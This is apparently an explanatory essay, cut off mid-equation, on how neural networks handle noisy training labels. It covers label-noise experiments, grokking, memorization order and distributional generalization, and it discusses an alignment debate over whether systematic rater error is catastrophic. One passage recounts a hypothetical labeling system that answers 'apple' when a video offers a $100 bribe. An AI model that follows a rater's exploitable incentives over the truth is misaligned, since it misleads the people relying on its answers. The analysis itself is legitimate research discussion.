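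### Why more noise takes more data

Noise increased the number of clean labels needed, even when the correct label was still the most common. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the training sets contained about 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Rolnick and colleagues found that the number of clean labels required rises slightly faster than in proportion to the noise ratio. Data beyond the required amount improved accuracy little.

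A counting argument gives roughly the same rule. The correct label leads each wrong one by $1/(1+\alpha)$ of all the labels. Because the counts fluctuate in a finite sample, the number of labels needed to reliably detect a lead of $g$ grows as $1/g^2$, which here is $(1+\alpha)^2$. Only one label in $1+\alpha$ is clean, so the number of clean labels needed grows roughly in proportion to $1+\alpha$. A network has to detect the same small lead in the same fluctuating sample, though it doesn't do so by counting labels.

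Rolnick and colleagues similarly suggest that training tolerates random labels because gradient descent averages over a batch of examples. Within each batch, the gradients from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while the gradients from correct labels add up. If so, larger batches should help, and they did on MNIST when the researchers varied the batch size from 32 to 256. The cancellation would also explain why smaller steps usually worked better at high noise.

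To see what would happen if the cancellation were perfect, they took the noisy labels out and put their average effect into the loss instead. For an image whose correct class is $c$, with $m$ classes, that loss is

$$-\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\ln p_c \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{m(1+\alpha)}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln p_k.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct label, scaled down. The second is lowest when all the classes have equal probability, so it flattens the output without favoring any wrong class. A two-layer convolutional network trained with this loss on MNIST lost no accuracy as $\alpha$ increased. The paper argues that this is because noise shrinks the useful gradient without changing its direction. That is slightly too strong, since the second term also pulls the output toward equal probabilities, but this pull can't make a wrong class more probable than the correct one.

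### The dispute over the digits result

In 2024 these experiments became the subject of an argument about whether biased raters would be catastrophic. The argument began with *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, in which Simplicia uses as evidence the MNIST handwritten-digit result with 20 noisy labels for each correct one.

The dialogue originally had her say 20 *wrong* labels for each correct one, which is impossible under her own condition that the correct label be the most common. With ten classes there are only nine wrong labels, so if each is rarer than the correct one, together they outnumber it by less than nine to one. A correction in the comments gives the example of ten clean labels and 200 random ones for the digit 0, which come to about 30 correct labels and 20 of each wrong one. The wrong labels outnumber the correct ones by six to one, but the correct label is still well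 ahead of each wrong one.

A commenter on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* objected that random noise is the easiest kind to remove, so the result is weak evidence about human raters. Another replied that the networks also learned well despite noise biased toward easily confused classes. The second commenter took this, along with some results on weak-to-strong training (training a more capable model on a less capable one's labels), as evidence that systematic rater error, the subject of item 20 of "AGI Ruin", is not obviously lethal.

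John Wentworth, who took up Doomimir's side in the comments, replied that the experimenters had always kept the correct label at least as common as any other. According to their graph, he noted, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one. Item 20 is about cases where the label people are most likely to give is wrong, and he argued from this result that the network would learn the wrong label in those cases. Wentworth is right about the design, and a tie between two labels should give an accuracy of about 50%. His initial claim that the experiments "confirm the general story" of item 20 was too strong, as a commenter pointed out. Learning the majority label is one step in Yudkowsky's argument and doesn't establish the rest. Wentworth added that he didn't consider the experiment very relevant either way.

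In the same reply, the commenter pointed out that a grader who often mislabels a digit in the same way, though less than half the time, is also making a regular error that can be described compactly. If such errors were as dangerous as item 20 claims, accuracy on new images should fall as the errors become more common. It hardly fell, so the commenter counted the result as evidence against item 20.

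Wentworth answered by distinguishing top-1 prediction from sampling. If a grader labels 20% of 1s as 7s, he expected a well-trained network to give "7" a probability of about 20% on a picture of a 1. Top-1 prediction doesn't show this because it returns only the most probable label. As the error rate rises, accuracy should stay nearly flat, drop to about 50% when the two labels are equally common, and fall close to zero once the wrong label is more common. The derivation above supports him. Both sides should have expected accuracy to stay flat while the correct label was more common, so finding this can't count much against either. But it does narrow the worry, because it means that a systematic error doesn't harm top-1 answers if it is less common than the correct label, however regular it is.

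A commenter then pointed out that the data don't fit Wentworth's account. Accuracy falls well before any tie, on a graph where the commenter said it should have been flat throughout, and top-five accuracy should not have fallen at all, because a strict majority of the labels were still correct. There is no such majority at the higher noise levels, but the objection holds without one. With five random labels per clean one on ImageNet, only about 17% of labels are correct, but the correct label is still some 200 times as common as any single wrong one, so a network at the lowest loss would always rank it first.

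So something besides the position of the lowest loss must have reduced accuracy. Another commenter suggested that the network had too little data to learn to ignore the noise, and asked whether adding noise had also reduced the number of correct labels. It had not, because Rolnick and colleagues held that number fixed, but their other results support the suggestion. Accuracy recovered with more data and with larger batches. It didn't fall at all when the noise was averaged exactly. This is the most direct evidence, because that run kept the same target and removed only the randomness. However, it used a small network on MNIST, and nobody in the exchange had a comparable run on ImageNet. Most likely, the top-1 account correctly describes where training is heading, and the early decline happens because the data is limited.

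### Where the vote takes place

The majority also has to be counted separately for each kind of input that the network can recognize, as a card example in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* shows. The example starts with a deck of 0s and a deck of 1s, and swaps cards between them until a third of each deck is wrong. If the wrong cards fall in random places, the best predictor always names the deck's majority card, and it scores 100% when tested on the original decks. If the wrong cards come in a fixed repeating order, such as every third card, the best predictor learns the order and reproduces the wrong cards, so it would miss a third of the original deck. The correct card has the same overall majority in both cases.

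The noise in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments resembled the shuffled deck. A wrong label could depend on the correct class but never on the individual image, so a smudged 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one. A network could learn that 7s in general were sometimes labeled "1", but there was no recognizable subset of 7s for which "1" was the most common label. The second birdwatcher labels most ravens correctly but always mislabels distant ones, so distant ravens do form such a subset.

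The vote doesn't determine how a network labels inputs that are missing from training. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* links to an example by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who imagined two systems for labeling videos. One predicts which label a person would give. The other relates videos to descriptions roughly as a person's brain does. The two could agree on ordinary videos, and so have the same loss. But if a video contained only a written offer of $100 for the label "apple", the first might answer "apple", because a person might take the money.

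In the comments, Simplicia's side argued that the chance of getting the first kind of system is an empirical question, which depends on how networks generalize and how engineers built the particular network. Wentworth, writing as Doomimir, disagreed, saying that the bribe is a simple idea that any capable learner would work out. This argument makes it plausible that a capable network could predict the rater's response to a bribe, but it doesn't show that training would make the network's own answer follow that prediction. If no training video contains a bribe, the loss is the same whether or not the network would answer that way.

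## Why shared patterns are learned before isolated errors

The lowest-loss output describes where training would end, given enough data and time. The strongest form of the structure-first reading is about the order in which a network learns before then. On this reading, a large network will eventually fit every wrong label in its training set, but it should learn what crows and ravens look like long before it fits the first birdwatcher's 500 slips. This is because each step of gradient descent lowers the average loss over many examples, and a change that helps with thousands of photographs lowers that average far more than a change that helps with one. Between those two points, the network should name the birds more accurately than the birdwatcher did, even in the mislabeled photographs.

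### Accuracy rises, then falls

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) altered labels as Zhang and colleagues had, but tracked the networks throughout training. They trained fully connected networks with two layers of 4,096 hidden units on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR10, with random labels on 20% to 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the random ones. Noisier training sets led to lower peak and final accuracy.

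*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), a replication with fully connected networks, measured how the networks labeled the mislabeled examples. After five epochs (passes through the training set), networks trained with 20% of the labels corrupted gave the correct label to 96% of the mislabeled examples, and those trained with 80% corrupted still did so for 83%. The networks had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels by then. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorization began around epoch 10, and after 200 epochs the networks had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

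Arpit and colleagues looked for signs that networks use shared patterns early in training. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded which examples it classified correctly. On real data, the networks classified some examples correctly nearly every time and others almost never, as one would expect if some examples fit a common pattern better than others. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, the examples differed about as much as they would by chance. They also measured the share of held-out images whose predicted class would change after an alteration too small for a person to notice. That share rose sharply as the networks moved on to fitting random labels, which suggests that the networks were drawing more complicated boundaries between the classes.

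"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" also tested whether regularization could slow memorization without harming what a network learns from real data. The experiments trained convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with either true or random labels, using several kinds of regularization at many strengths. Dropout worked best, greatly reducing the share of random labels that a network fitted, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were true. It worked better still in combination with training on images slightly altered to fool the network. These results qualify Zhang and colleagues' finding that ordinary regularization doesn't prevent memorization, since some kinds do limit it at sufficient strength. However, the experiments compared a dataset with true labels to one with random labels, so they don't show that dropout would selectively prevent a network from memorizing the wrong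 labels in a mixture.

### Why the early steps follow the majority

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports the same two phases in a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR10 with 40% of the labels flipped. It also proves that the phases occur even in a linear classifier, which is simple enough to show why they occur.

In their model, each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from one of two clusters, centered at $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. Every number also contains random noise of size $\sigma$. The noise is small in any one direction, but over thousands of directions it adds up to much more than the distance between the centers. The label of example $i$ is $s_i = +1$ or $-1$. With probability $\Delta$, a coin toss replaces the label, so about $\Delta/2$ of the labels are wrong.

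The classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and predicts the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. If $p_i$ is the probability it currently gives to the label of example $i$, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)\, s_i x_i.$$

Each example therefore pulls the weights along its own input, with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gives its label. The vector $s_i x_i$ is $v$ plus noise for a correctly labeled example and $-v$ plus noise for a wrongly labeled one. At the start, every $p_i$ is close to one half, so all examples pull about equally hard. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, the pulls along $v$ add up to a net pull toward the right answer, proportional to $1 - \Delta$. The noise parts point in different directions, so they don't add up in the same way.

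As the classifier improves, $p_i$ approaches 1 on the correctly labeled examples, which weakens their pulls, and falls on the wrongly labeled ones, which strengthens theirs. Once the pulls along $v$ cancel, the largest remaining contributions come from wrong labels, each pulling along the noise in its own input. The classifier can fit the wrong labels one at a time by following those directions.

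The theorem makes this precise for any $\Delta$ below 1, assuming that $\sigma$ is below some threshold that depends on $\Delta$, that $d/n$ lies between $1 - \Delta/2$ and 1, and that $n$ and $d$ are very large. Then, with probability approaching 1, every step before some time $T$ points substantially toward $v$, where $T$ is at least of the order of $1/\eta$ steps for step size $\eta$. By time $T$, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabeled training examples, scored against their true labels, has risen from about one half to more than 0.9999. If training continues forever, the classifier eventually fits every label, including the wrong ones.

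With $\Delta = 0.4$, a fifth of the labels are wrong, and each of 10,000 examples would have to consist of between 8,000 and 10,000 numbers. The lower limit on $d/n$ is probably stricter than necessary, because it rises as the share of wrong labels falls, even though a few wrong labels should be easier to fit than many. The near-perfect accuracy at time $T$ also depends on $\sigma$ being very small.

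The most important assumption here is that the coin tosses don't depend on the input. This is true for the first birdwatcher but not the second. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, whose features are fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues point out that label noise enters a deep network's gradient through the same difference between prediction and label, but a deep network also changes its features during training, which the proof doesn't cover.

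### One hundred ravens

A small example shows how much depends on whether errors have something in common. Suppose a training set includes 100 similar photographs of ravens, and 20 of them carry the label "crow". A linear classifier has one weight, $a$, for the appearance that all 100 share, and a separate weight $b_i$ for whatever is peculiar to photograph $i$. It gives that photograph the label "raven" with probability

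$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b_i)}}.$$

All the weights start at zero, so every probability starts at 0.5, and each photograph pulls with the same strength, which we can set to 1. Eighty photographs pull the shared weight $a$ toward "raven" and 20 pull it toward "crow", for a net pull of 60. Only one photograph pulls on each $b_i$, with strength 1. After the first step, $a$ is 60 times as large as any $b_i$, and the classifier leans toward "raven" on all 100 photographs, including the 20 mislabeled ones.

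The pulls on $a$ balance when the classifier gives "raven" a probability of 0.8, because $80 \times 0.2 = 20 \times 0.8$. After that, training fits the wrong labels almost entirely through the separate weights. If each step changes a weight by 0.01 times the summed pulls $(1 - p_i)$ on it, the classifier gives "raven" a probability above 0.75 on every photograph after ten steps. It classifies the mislabeled birds as crows only after about 240 steps.

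Now suppose the 20 wrong labels come from the second birdwatcher, so all 20 photographs were taken from far away. The classifier gets one more weight, which affects its answer only on distant birds. All 20 photographs pull on this weight together, so it starts with a pull of 20 toward "crow". That is a third of the pull toward "raven" on the shared weight, but 20 times the pull on any separate weight. The classifier now calls the distant ravens crows after 13 steps instead of about 240, and it never gives them a probability of "raven" much above 0.6. Stopping training early would therefore hardly help the engineer avoid the second birdwatcher's consistent error, although it would prevent the classifier from learning the first birdwatcher's isolated ones.

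How early the classifier learns a pattern depends on how many examples share it and how easily the classifier can detect it, not on whether the labels are true. If the 80 "raven" labels were the wrong ones, every number in this calculation would be the same, and the classifier would fit the 20 correct labels late. If distance showed up only half as strongly in the input, its weight would at first have a quarter of the effect, because halving the feature's strength halves both how much training changes the weight and how much the weight changes the answer.

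Isolated correct labels should therefore also be learned late, and experiments on image classifiers support this. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) tracked the internal representations of networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs. It describes a first phase in which a network learns general features and a second in which it memorizes mislabeled and atypical examples. A correctly labeled white raven would be learned in the second phase, along with isolated errors. The phases were easier to distinguish with plain gradient descent than with the widely used Adam optimizer, and in vision transformers than in residual networks.

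Once a network has learned a pattern, it also memorizes exceptions to that pattern more slowly. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained one copy of an image classifier on clean CIFAR10 labels and another on labels with 50% noise, then trained each copy on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The copy trained on clean labels, which had a test accuracy of 95%, took 99 steps to adopt the wrong label, while the copy trained on noisy labels, at 58%, took two steps. This second round of training included no other examples, so the delay came from what the network had already learned. But 99 steps is a short time, and repeated training on an isolated error did overcome the pattern.

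### When memorizing comes first

Networks sometimes learn a rule that holds for every example only after memorizing the training examples, although the sharing argument seems to imply that the rule should come first. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports such cases. In one, a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, was trained on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. It saw half of the possible problems, all with correct answers, and was tested on the rest. It answered nearly all the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but could solve almost none of the new ones until about 100,000 steps, and approached perfect accuracy on them only after nearly a million. The paper calls this late improvement "grokking".

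Every equation in the training set followed the rule, so the rule was as widely shared as a pattern can be, but the network could not easily detect it. Each number reached the network as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Unlike two photographs of ravens, two division problems with the same answer do not look alike before any training. To use the rule, the network first had to build a representation of the numbers in which the rule was simple to apply, whereas it could store the answers separately without such a representation.

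This roughly explains the delay, but its length depends heavily on the training setup. The million-step run used no weight decay, to show how late the jump can come. In other runs, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to learn the rule. When more of the problems were in the training set, accuracy on new problems rose at about the same time as accuracy on the training problems. On another task, near the smallest training sets that worked, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the wait by 40% to 50%.

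Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the size of the network's weights, which affects training loss and test loss differently. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images and language and removed it from arithmetic. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that changing only the order of a network's arithmetic training examples removed the memorizing phase. With one fixed order, the network began solving new problems in the first epoch, while with a random order it memorized the training set and solved no new problems within 5,000 epochs.

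Grokking is a counterexample to the claim that networks always learn the rule before the individual examples. But it gives little support to the literal reading, because further training on the same labels moved Power and colleagues' network toward the rule. It does show that stopping early can be a mistake, since after 10,000 steps that network had memorized the training answers but not yet learned the rule.

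A stronger challenge would be a network that fits wrong labels before correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report this for two-layer networks learning addition modulo 113, with some answers, chosen at random, replaced by wrong ones. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. They attribute the effect to the small size of the wrongly labeled group, which means a training step can lower the loss more per example in that group than in the larger one, even when fitting one group partly interferes with fitting the other. Each step used the whole training set, and they expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because different batches contain different wrong labels.

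This is consistent with the account of sharing. Before an arithmetic network has found the rule, a correct answer is an isolated fact, so it has no advantage over a wrong one. The result would matter more if it held for ordinary images, and Liu and Lu present a test on MNIST as evidence that it does. With 5% of labels wrong, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones after one step. But a network could produce those figures without memorizing anything. It misread about 97% of the digits, and there are nine wrong digits for each image. If a wrong label is drawn evenly from those nine, as it was in the arithmetic experiments, the network's answer should match the wrong label by chance in about $97/9 \approx 10.8\%$ of cases. After the second step, 46% of the correct labels matched, and the same calculation predicts about 6.0% for the wrong ones, compared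 with a measured 6.5%. So in the MNIST test, the network begins with bad guesses and then quickly learns the shared pattern.

### The rule and the errors in one network

A network trained on corrupted arithmetic data can learn the true rule and also fit the false labels, although both readings tend to treat these as alternatives. Power and colleagues gave some of their training problems the answers to other problems. The networks fitted every training answer, including the false ones, yet up to 1,000 false answers barely affected how much data they needed to learn the rule. Larger numbers of false answers hindered learning significantly.

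In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) examined how one network can both learn a shared pattern and memorize isolated errors. They trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers corrupted. Without regularization, the networks reproduced nearly all the corrupted answers and also solved nearly all the new problems.

Doshi and colleagues could partly separate the units that solve new problems from those that reproduce corrupted answers. In a network that has learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, a unit's weights rise and fall in a regular wave from one number to the next. The researchers scored each unit by how close its weights came to a single wave, then removed units one by one. When they removed the least wavelike units first, the network reproduced fewer of the corrupted answers, but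 its accuracy on new problems stayed high. Removing the most wavelike units first left it unable to solve new problems, though it still reproduced the corrupted answers.

With weight decay or dropout added, the corrupted answers disappeared without any pruning. The networks first reached high accuracy on both the training labels and new problems. With further training, they unlearned the corrupted answers and gave the true sums instead, so accuracy on the training labels dropped to about 65%, the share of labels that were correct. Accuracy on new problems stayed at 100%. A plausible reason is that weight decay penalizes every weight. The weights that encode the rule help with thousands of problems, but the extra weights that store one false answer help only with that answer.

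With too few training problems or too many corrupted answers, however, the networks memorized everything and did no better than chance on new problems. Even then, a network may contain more of the rule than its answers show. Liu and Lu trained networks with 80% of the answers wrong, then kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights. The filtered networks solved nearly all the new problems, although memorized errors had spoiled most of the original networks' answers. This method worked because the researchers already knew what the rule looks like inside such a network. A more general method, which divided the network into one part for the rule and one for the errors, recovered less.

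Something similar happens outside arithmetic. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) found that a network's inner layers retain much of the information needed to label new inputs correctly, even after the network's test accuracy has fallen. A simple classifier trained on those layers can label new inputs more accurately than the network does.

In all of these experiments the false answers were random. Doshi and colleagues' networks could unlearn them easily because the answers had no pattern in common. If the grader had instead been off by one whenever the first number was even, a few units could have represented the mistake for thousands of problems, and weight decay would have been much less likely to remove it.

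### When test error falls a second time

Arpit and colleagues' experiments suggest that accuracy on new inputs rises, peaks and then declines as a network fits the noise. If training continues long enough, the decline sometimes reverses. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows this for a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 with 20% random labels. The network's test error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent.

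The paper explains the shape as the sum of two U-shaped curves. Suppose that two parts of what the network learns each lower the test error at first and raise it later by fitting noise, but one does so more slowly. If the resulting curves reach their lowest points at different times, their sum can have two dips with a hump between them.

Whether the second dip appears depends on the network and the noise. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10 with 20% noisy labels showed it only if they were wide enough to fit the training data. In narrower ones, the test error did not fall again within 4,000 epochs. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the noise for 18-layer residual networks of several widths. With no added noise, the test error kept falling. With 10% random labels, wide networks had two clear dips, but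 the first was lower, so stopping early gave the better model. With about 2.5% to 5% random labels, wide networks did best at the end of training.

The first birdwatcher's 5% slip rate is at the edge of that last range. An engineer with a wide network might therefore get the most accurate names for new birds by training it long after it starts to fit the slips. This complicates both readings. The structure-first reading has to allow that stopping before the slips are fitted isn't always best. The literal reading has to account for a network that grows more accurate on new photographs while it continues to match the grader's slips on old ones.

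Double descent resembles grokking, and Power and colleagues saw the loss on new problems fall, rise and fall again. They suspect the two are different, because in grokking the second fall comes long after the training loss has become very small, and accuracy on new problems doesn't drop beforehand.

### Small language models

Recent experiments have looked for the same order of learning in language models. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, written as text, and gave 5% of them wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so correct addition could not produce any of the wrong digits. The researchers scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers.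 It began to switch to the wrong digits only after step 5,000, and by the end of training it had memorized nearly all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues converted the activity of each layer of the finished model into a prediction, as though the model ended there. Just before the final layer, the correct digit was the top prediction for about 50% of the mislabeled sums, and the memorized digit was for about 10%. After the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model was still computing the correct sum, then replacing it with the memorized digit at the end.

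A second task showed that the memorized answers depended on the correct calculation. A model had to answer questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is, which requires identifying the mentor first. When the researchers erased the information about the mentor from the model's inner layers, the model became much less likely to produce the wrong names it had memorized for mislabeled questions, even though it could in principle have stored those names directly. In these models, training therefore added the errors to the general method instead of replacing it. Du and colleagues don't claim that the general method is always learned first, and they mention grokking as a counterexample.

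These models are tiny and learned from synthetic data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a similar order across different language models during ordinary training, but it does not examine errors. The obvious missing experiment would make the wrong sums follow a rule, such as forgetting to carry whenever the last two digits add up to more than 15. Thousands of sums would share that mistake, so a model that could detect those cases would probably learn it before step 5,000.

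## Whether memorized errors appear on new inputs

Du and colleagues trained transformers that memorized nearly all of 2,000 wrong sums and still added new numbers correctly. But image classifiers trained until they fit every label, including the wrong ones, tend to repeat the grader's errors on new images, about as often as the grader made them.

### Cats labeled as objects

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted the CIFAR10 images into two classes, animals and objects, and then relabeled 30% of the cats as objects. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a wide residual network until it fit every training label, then tested it on new images. The network classified about 30% of the new cats as objects, but the wrong labels had little effect on how it classified other animals.

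The network learned to separate cats from other animals, although no label identified which animals were cats. It gave cats the same mixture of labels that they had in training. The errors did not spread thinly across all the animals, and they did not disappear even though 97% of the labels were correct.

Like the second birdwatcher's errors, these wrong labels fall only on a recognizable kind of image, here cats. But as with the first birdwatcher's slips, nothing in a picture shows which cats have the wrong label.

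The pattern held in more complicated cases. In one experiment, each image in a CIFAR10 class had a 50% chance of keeping its label, a 20% chance of getting the label of a second class, and a 30% chance of getting that of a third. The network confused the same pairs of classes on new images, at similar rates. Decision trees showed the same pattern on several small tables of data, including one of DNA sequences.

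### Matching the grader's frequencies

Ordinary generalization compares one number, the error rate, on training and test inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal compare many. Let $T(x, \hat y)$ be any statistic between 0 and 1 that depends on an input $x$ and the network's answer $\hat y$. For example, $T$ could be 1 when $x$ is a cat and the answer is "object", and 0 otherwise. A network $f$ shows distributional generalization for a set of such statistics if, for every $T$ in the set,

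$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{training set}}\,[T(x, f(x))] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{test set}}\,[T(x, f(x))].$$

If the only statistic is whether the answer is wrong, the definition describes ordinary generalization. An interpolating network's answers on the training set are the grader's labels, so the definition means that its answers on new inputs have the same statistics as those labels.

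This can't hold for every statistic, because a network can't match frequencies within a group of inputs that it can't recognize. The feature calibration conjecture therefore restricts the claim. Let $L(x)$ be the group to which input $x$ belongs. The grouping is distinguishable if a network of the same kind, trained on the same number of examples with the groups as labels, would put a new input in its correct group with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The conjecture is that for every distinguishable grouping, an interpolating network satisfies

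$$(L(x), f(x)) \;\approx_\varepsilon\; (L(x), y),$$

where $y$ is the label the grader would give, and $\approx_\varepsilon$ means that no event differs in probability by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two sides.

A plain fully connected network misclassifies about 37% of ordinary CIFAR10 images and can't reliably tell cats from dogs. The conjecture therefore doesn't predict that this network will single out cats, and Nakkiran and Bansal found that the network didn't reproduce the cat result. But a network that can learn to recognize distant ravens should give them the second birdwatcher's label.

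The conjecture covers "natural" distributions without defining them, and Nakkiran and Bansal say they don't know exactly which data and classifiers it holds for. Most of the support for it comes from experiments on small image datasets.

### The case with a proof

The conjecture has been proved for one simple classifier, nearest neighbor, which stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It interpolates because each training example is its own nearest neighbor.

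Let $\hat x$ be the nearest neighbor of a new input $x$, and let $\hat y$ be the label on $\hat x$, which is also the classifier's answer. If the grouping is distinguishable for this classifier, then $\hat x$ belongs to the same group as $x$ except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Replacing $L(x)$ with $L(\hat x)$ therefore changes the distribution of $(L(x), \hat y)$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes that the nearest neighbor of a random new input is distributed like a random input, to within some small $\delta$. Since $\hat y$ is the grader's label for $\hat x$, the pair $(L(\hat x), \hat y)$ then has the same distribution as $(L(x), y)$ to within $\delta$. The distributions of $(L(x), \hat y)$ and $(L(x), y)$ therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon + \delta$.

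In the example, a new cat's nearest neighbor is usually a training cat, and 30% of training cats are labeled "object". Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that deep networks are local in a similar sense, with each answer depending mostly on training examples that the network treats as close to the input. They haven't proved this for networks.

### Why the ideal network would get the cats right

A network that reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data would give every cat a 70% probability of being an animal, so its top-1 prediction would be right for every cat. The interpolating network also outputs its top-1 prediction, but it gets about 30% of cats wrong, as it would if it sampled from the 70:30 mixture.

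The difference arises because the training set is finite and each cat appears in it with one label. To fit every training label, the network must make "object" its top prediction for 30% of the training cats, so it may do the same for a new cat that it treats as similar to one of those. The choice of loss doesn't explain the result, because Nakkiran and Bansal saw the same matching in decision trees and other methods that don't minimize cross-entropy.

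They also checked whether the errors fall on different inputs from one training run to the next, as they would if each classifier were sampling its answers. They trained 100 kernel classifiers, which combine the training labels according to how similar each training image is to the new one. Each was trained on 5,000 random MNIST digits, with a fresh random 40% of the 0s relabeled as 1s. For each test image, they compared how often the 100 classifiers gave each label with that label's probability under the relabeling. The two differed by 0.036 on average, so a typical new 0 was labeled "1" by roughly 40 of the 100 classifiers.

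Prolonged training can therefore make a network reproduce minority errors, which the ideal top-1 network would never make. It can also make the network reproduce fewer majority errors than the ideal top-1 network would. Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled images from one CIFAR10 class as another with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1, and the network mislabeled new images from that class at roughly the same rate. When 70% of the labels in a class are wrong, the ideal top-1 network gets every image in that class wrong, while the interpolating network gets about 30% right.

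At least when the errors are random, the network copies only their rate. After fitting all of the first birdwatcher's labels exactly, it should misname about 5% of new birds, but they won't be the ones the birdwatcher would have mislabeled by a slip of the finger.

### Stopping early and taking a vote

Nakkiran and Bansal also studied networks that had not yet fitted all their training labels. Throughout training, they recorded how often a wide residual network confused each pair of CIFAR10 classes. Early on, it had fitted few of the wrong labels and made few of the corresponding errors on new images. The two then rose together and stayed closely matched. Kernel classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly when the researchers varied the regularization. With stronger regularization, the classifiers fitted fewer of the wrong labels and made correspondingly fewer of those errors on new digits. These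 results are consistent with the early phase of training, in which networks learn the shared pattern before they fit isolated errors.

Having several networks vote can remove errors without stopping training early. If a network calls a given cat an object in 30% of training runs, most networks in a large group will call it an animal. With eleven networks that err independently, the majority would be wrong on about 8% of cats instead of 30%. Full independence requires separate training sets, although Nakkiran and Bansal sometimes got a similar benefit from new random starting weights alone. They found that groups of interpolating networks came much closer than single networks to always giving the most likely label, which also makes the groups exceptions to the conjecture. Voting does not correct the second birdwatcher's errors, because every network learns the same rule about distant birds.

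### Benign and tempered overfitting

Theorists study the same problem by asking what happens to an interpolating method as its training set grows. Let $R_n$ be its average error after training on $n$ examples, scored on new examples whose labels contain the same noise, and let $R^*$ be the lowest error that any method could achieve. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguish three outcomes for a problem with $K$ equally common classes:

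| Overfitting | Error as $n$ grows | Effect of the fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches $R^*$ | None in the limit |
| Tempered | Settles between $R^*$ and $1 - 1/K$ | A lasting loss of accuracy |
| Catastrophic | Approaches $1 - 1/K$ | No better than guessing |

To see which outcome applies to deep networks, Mallinar and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR10 images of animals and vehicles, with different shares of the labels flipped, until the networks fit every training label. Larger training sets did not bring the error on correctly labeled test images down to zero. As the sets grew, the error rate approached roughly the share of labels flipped, so flipping 10% of the labels made about 10% of the answers wrong. This is tempered overfitting, and a sampler would produce the same result. A small fully connected network trained on slightly noisy labels failed to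 learn to give the same answer for every input, even when every true label was the same.

When training was stopped early at the best point, residual networks classifying photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1 approached zero error on new inputs as the training set grew, despite considerable label noise. When the same networks were trained until they fit every training label, their error leveled off at a value that increased with the noise.

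Most proofs of benign overfitting assume that each input has more dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR10 does not meet this assumption, because it has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 numbers each. Harutyunyan (2023) reviews this literature in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* and concludes that memorizing wrong labels is harmless in particular settings but significantly reduces accuracy in typical deep learning.

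Mallinar and colleagues show how dimension matters in kernel regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes. A kernel method fits some components of a function more readily than others, and a series of values $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ measures how readily. If these values shrink as $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error of an interpolating method tends to

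$$\alpha\,\sigma^2,$$

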